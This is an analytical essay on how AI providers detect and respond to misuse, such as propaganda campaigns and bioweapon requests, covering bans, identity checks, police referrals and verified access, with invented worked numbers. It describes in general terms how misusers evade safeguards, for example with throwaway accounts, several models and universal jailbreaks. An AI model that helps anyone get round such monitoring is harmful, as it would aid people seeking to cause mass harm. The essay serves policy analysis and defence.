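On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian campaign ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at the second-highest level on a six-point scale because the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

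The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles to real news sites. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a hired company. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that OpenAI informed the authorities about the Russian and Iranian campaigns. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran them.

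Both campaigns took the risk of exposure seriously enough to use false names, but they were already doing so before OpenAI caught them. No report has yet shown what either group did after the ban, so the only known change is the loss of their accounts.

Earlier cases suggest that such groups often continue after being exposed. OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the same group had returned and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The group appeared to be a marketing company. Unlike an intelligence officer, a contractor of this kind could lose its client after being exposed, but exposure did not stop this group.

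In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that claimed to be in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* notes that the operators had already been disguising their location, because OpenAI blocks users in Russia. They had used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts, and most of the articles on the institute's website were copies of other people's academic papers, so they could keep the website going without ChatGPT. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* found that the website was still online and posting new material after the ban.

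Some operators plan for bans. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address and used it for one conversation before abandoning it. Nobody has shown that this person worked for a state, but a state-backed team could easily do the same. Banning an account its owner has already abandoned does the owner no harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that more and more of the groups OpenAI caught appeared to be using several AI models, so losing access to any one of them matters less.

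A propaganda team's incentives may also differ from those of the government that pays for it. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could claim credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation that may have exaggerated their social media impact. Their employers might prefer a campaign that nobody traces, but a team that has to justify its budget could show them OpenAI's report as independent proof that politicians were paying attention.

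## What is monitoring worth against people it does not deter?

A provider that can't deter a committed or state-backed actor can still withhold help, slow the project down, give investigators evidence, and lead the police to a person or a laboratory. These benefits depend on what happens after detection, and a ban by itself contributes little to most of them.

### What must follow detection

Withholding help works if the provider detects a dangerous request before the model answers it, and if the person can't get the answer elsewhere. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a developer could estimate the effect. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they need. Suppose a novice wants to make r requests at a rate of Q a day. Without safeguards, he finishes in r/Q days. With them, he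 reaches the same point, and the same chance of success, after

r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time he spends evading the safeguards.

For example, 120 requests at three a day take 40 days. If safeguards add half a day to each request, they take 100 days. Someone who gives up after 60 days gets through only 72 requests, which he could have finished in 24 days using an AI without safeguards. But someone willing to keep going for two years gets all 120 answers, two months late. Safeguards that only cause delay therefore work best against impatient people, and a committed actor may be very patient. The model also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so we can learn little from it about state-backed teams.

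Clymer and colleagues count a ban as extra time too. In their scheme, separate testers measure how long a banned user needs to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time for every ban. A ban alone does nothing beyond causing this delay. If regaining access takes three days, ten bans delay a project by thirty days. The delay is shorter if the person spends those days working in the laboratory, and there is none if he has spare accounts ready.

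A thirty-day delay is useful only if something happens during it. A supplier might become suspicious, or a relative might call the police. If a plot has a 5 percent chance of being discovered each month, the chance over a year is 46 percent, and a thirteenth month raises it to 49 percent. A delay also gives the provider time to repair its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated the effects of publishing a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works for any request. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because plots take time to complete. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would have acted before the risk exceeded the limit.

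Evidence has value only if the provider keeps it, can connect it to a real person and gives it to someone who can use it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that US law allows providers to disclose messages in response to a legal order, or in an emergency if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A plan to make a biological weapon over the next year may not qualify as an emergency. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 government requests for the content of conversations, but only one of ten emergency requests. Ten requests are too few to show much, but ordinary legal orders seem more dependable than emergency requests. However, they require investigators who already have a suspect.

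Information can also be useful without proving a crime, as long as someone reads it. Anthropic argued in a September 2026 report, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that providers increasingly see threats that governments can't. A government that learns about a suspicious research project could refuse to export equipment to it, even if no court would convict anyone.

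Arrest and seizure require the most, because the provider has to refer the case and the police have to identify the person, find legal grounds to act and get there before the attack. But an arrest can end a lone attacker's project even if he is proud to go to prison, and if the police seize the only batch of a poison, they stop that attack even if he escapes. Police can rarely arrest a team that its own government protects, although other countries may still intercept its supplies.

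### Far fewer misusers, almost as much danger

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an AI service if it were not monitored. Monitoring deters 80 percent of the impulsive ones, 40 percent of the criminals and none of the committed actors. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone who misuses the service anyway will cause a mass-casualty attack.

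| Group | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Chance of an attack per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 900 | 180 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Criminal | 90 | 54 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Committed | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 244 | |

The number of misusers falls by 76 percent, but the expected number of attacks falls by only about 9 percent, from 0.118 to 0.107. Stopping a single committed actor by any means would reduce the expected number of attacks by 0.01, nearly as much as deterring 756 other people did. A provider could therefore truthfully report a large fall in misuse when the risk of a catastrophe had hardly changed. Deterring those 756 people is still worthwhile, because they include people who would defraud pensioners or threaten a former girlfriend.

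Deterrence also makes the committed actors easier to find, because it raises their share of the misusers from 1 to 4.1 percent. Investigators who have time to examine 100 cases chosen at random would find about four committed actors on average instead of one.

This advantage exists only after somebody has removed the false alarms. Suppose each misuser sets off one flag and the software also flags 38,000 harmless conversations, as in the earlier example. Committed actors then account for one flag in 3,900 before the others are deterred and one in about 3,820 afterwards, a difference no reviewer would notice. Deterrence therefore helps investigators working on confirmed cases much more than it helps the software find them.

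### An early plan and what became of it

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in 2024 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a system that relies on catching people who try to misuse AI, because training models to refuse reliably might be too difficult. It recommends removing data on subjects such as virology from the general model's training. Scientists would get a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, after showing a document such as a passport. Several AI monitors would check their questions, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would permanently ban the user and refer the case to the FBI.

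The plan assumes that a terrorist has to ask many questions and that the provider needs to catch only one. If monitors have a 5 percent chance of catching each question, they have a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one in 100. If ten good answers are enough for the terrorist, that chance falls to 40 percent. Redwood Research expects a plot to need hundreds or thousands of questions, though it concedes that fewer than 30 might be enough if the answers were exceptionally good. Clymer and colleagues also find it hard to argue that safeguards are sufficient when a few requests could cause great harm.

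Even a 99.4 percent chance of catching each plotter would let about one in 170 through, so if 200 people tried, at least one would probably get the help. Redwood Research proposes that the provider substantially tighten its monitoring or close the service if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the provider's models.

By 2026 the largest providers had adopted parts of this plan. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to selected companies that passed its checks (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). Eligible organisations worldwide could use it from June (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI also offers vetted organisations wider use of its general models for biology. The terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require applicants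 to prove their identity and affiliation, explain their research, put someone in charge of watching for insider threats, and report any misuse within 24 hours. Under a similar programme, OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, the models give fuller answers on sensitive subjects but still refuse to help make weapons, and use is still monitored.

Computer security researchers can apply as individuals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they have to show government identification and, since September 1, 2026, log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. The device makes a verified account much harder to steal, but it can't stop the owner from lending the account to someone.

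Identity checks for other users are less common. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses them for "a few use cases" and asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for identification. For ordinary users, Anthropic's newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, also block many biology questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

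Providers seem least willing to adopt Redwood Research's rule on referrals. OpenAI banned the users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation without telling the police, though it is unclear how many of them the company's reviewers would have considered bioterrorists.

### Comparing the proposals

In the earlier example of people planning a biological attack, the provider detected half of them, but it referred so few cases that the chance of arrest was only 1 percent. With the same invented numbers, some proposals increase this chance much more than others:

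| Change | Chance of arrest |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Courts double the sentence | 1% |
| Identity checks raise the share of referrals that lead to an arrest from 50 to 80 percent | 1.6% |
| The provider refers 50 percent of the cases it recognises as dangerous, instead of 5 percent | 10% |
| Both identity checks and more referrals | 16% |

Knowing a plotter's name is of little use unless the provider passes it on, so identity checks add only 0.6 percentage points if the provider refers few cases, but 6 points if it refers half of them.

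The checks also make bans more effective. If they raise the time needed to regain access from three days to thirty, ten bans delay a project by 300 days instead of 30. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) recommends stronger identity or payment checks because software that looks for patterns across conversations needs a record of which ones belong to the same person. But a terrorist group can pass the checks by sending a member with a clean record, and a government can give its team genuine passports in false names.

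Identity checks reduce privacy because they can connect a person's name to intimate conversations. Anthropic leaves the ID images with a contractor, Persona, and promises not to train its models on them, though it can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting any legally required monitoring to specific signs of catastrophic misuse and deleting the data after a fixed period. He also warns that a legal duty to report misuse could backfire by leading companies to look for less of it.

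Specialist access changes what people can get, whether or not anyone detects them. An attacker with no laboratory can't easily pass as a vaccine company. But the restrictions also exclude honest scientists who don't work for an eligible organisation. At first only qualified business customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, so a student or a scientist at a poor university abroad could not. A state-backed programme might qualify more easily. The Soviet institutes that posed as civilian could presumably have supplied convincing paperwork, and most of their staff would have sincerely described their work as peaceful. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring customers after verifying them.

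Sharing information between companies makes it harder to move a project to another service. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, including chemical and biological ones, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives potential threat actors and methods of attack as examples of what members may share. A shared list of banned users would go further, but one company's mistake could then shut a scientist out of every major service. It would be fairer for each company to treat another's ban as a reason to examine the user's account, and then make its own decision.

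Faster review limits how much help a person gets before anyone intervenes. Suppose a plotter needs 100 answers and asks three questions a day, which takes about 33 days. If each question has a 5 percent chance of being flagged, the first flag comes after 20 questions on average, or about a week. A reviewer who acts the next day would then stop him with less than a quarter of the answers he needs, while one who takes four weeks would act after he has finished. Redwood Research suggests pausing an account while several of its questions await review. An innocent scientist would lose some working time, but a pause would do far less harm than a permanent ban or a police visit.

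More referrals could help most against committed actors, but they would also harm innocent people most. Suppose 10,000 biologists and five people who want a weapon use a service, and the software flags 50 of the biologists and four of the five. If the provider refers everyone flagged, 50 of the 54 referrals are mistakes. If reviewers first clear 45 of the flagged biologists and none of the four, nine referrals remain, and four of them are correct.

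Reviewers may struggle to tell legitimate users from dangerous ones. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone who wants a biological weapon could ask many of the same questions. Anthropic relied partly on the researchers' attempts to hide their location and purpose. Concealment is a useful warning sign, but a scientist in a country where Claude isn't available has an innocent reason to hide his location. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural specialists now help OpenAI with difficult cases of possible violence. Biologists could do the same for suspicious research.

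OpenAI has also defended a high threshold for police referrals on the grounds that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by a law firm. That harm is real, but the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting was 18, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. A provider that never refers troubled teenagers to the police will miss the few who are about to kill.

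Harsher penalties add almost no deterrence for people who already accept death or prison. Redwood Research also suggests suing banned users for breach of contract and considering at least temporary bans for their close associates. A lawsuit wouldn't deter a suicidal attacker. Banning associates might prevent a colleague from continuing the project, but it could also punish an entire laboratory for one person's conduct. The evidence from Israel suggests that penalties on people who have done nothing wrong can backfire.

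None of these measures works on a model that someone runs on his own computer, as Redwood Research acknowledges about its own plan. If monitoring drives a plotter to such a model, the provider can no longer stop him and investigators lose his conversations as evidence. The public may still gain if the other model is much less capable, because a slower plot is more likely to be exposed. If a one-year project takes two years, and we keep the earlier assumption of a 5 percent monthly chance that the plot comes to light in some other way, the chance of exposure rises from 46 to 71 percent. If the unmonitored model is just as good, the public only loses its best chance of detecting him.

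### Where to put the effort

Providers that want to reduce misuse as a whole have good reason to concentrate on certainty. Most misusers probably have something to lose, and every response to the others begins with detection. Mistakes also do less harm when penalties are mild. A provider that pauses 50 biologists' accounts for a day can apologise and restore them, but it can't undo 50 police searches. The argument weakens once a provider detects many dangerous users but only bans them, because the money would then be better spent on what happens after detection.

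The most serious cases therefore call for a heavier consequence, namely referral to the police rather than a longer prison sentence. Police can search a home and seize a poison, which a provider can't do. The prospect of prison may also deter an accomplice who wants to return to his family, even if it doesn't deter the attacker. But providers should reserve referrals for people who show signs of planning serious harm, because innocent people would suffer most if every forbidden question led to a police visit.

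Denial should arguably take priority against committed actors, because it can work on people who don't fear punishment. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit or punish harmful uses after someone has gained access to a capability, since restricting the capability also hinders good uses. They make an exception when the possible harm is very severe, other measures work poorly and the provider can target the restriction narrowly. Mass-casualty weapons clearly meet the first condition, and the second is largely met when people can't be deterred. The third is harder to meet in biology, where the same answer may help to make a vaccine or a weapon. Verified access is an attempt to meet it by restricting who gets the answer instead of withholding it from everyone.

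Denial can also happen outside an AI service. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out. Clymer and colleagues note that society can reduce an attacker's chance of success, or the damage he does, without strengthening the AI's safeguards. For instance, many companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous pathogens, and they can refuse to supply a sequence to someone who planned his weapon on an unmonitored model or without AI.
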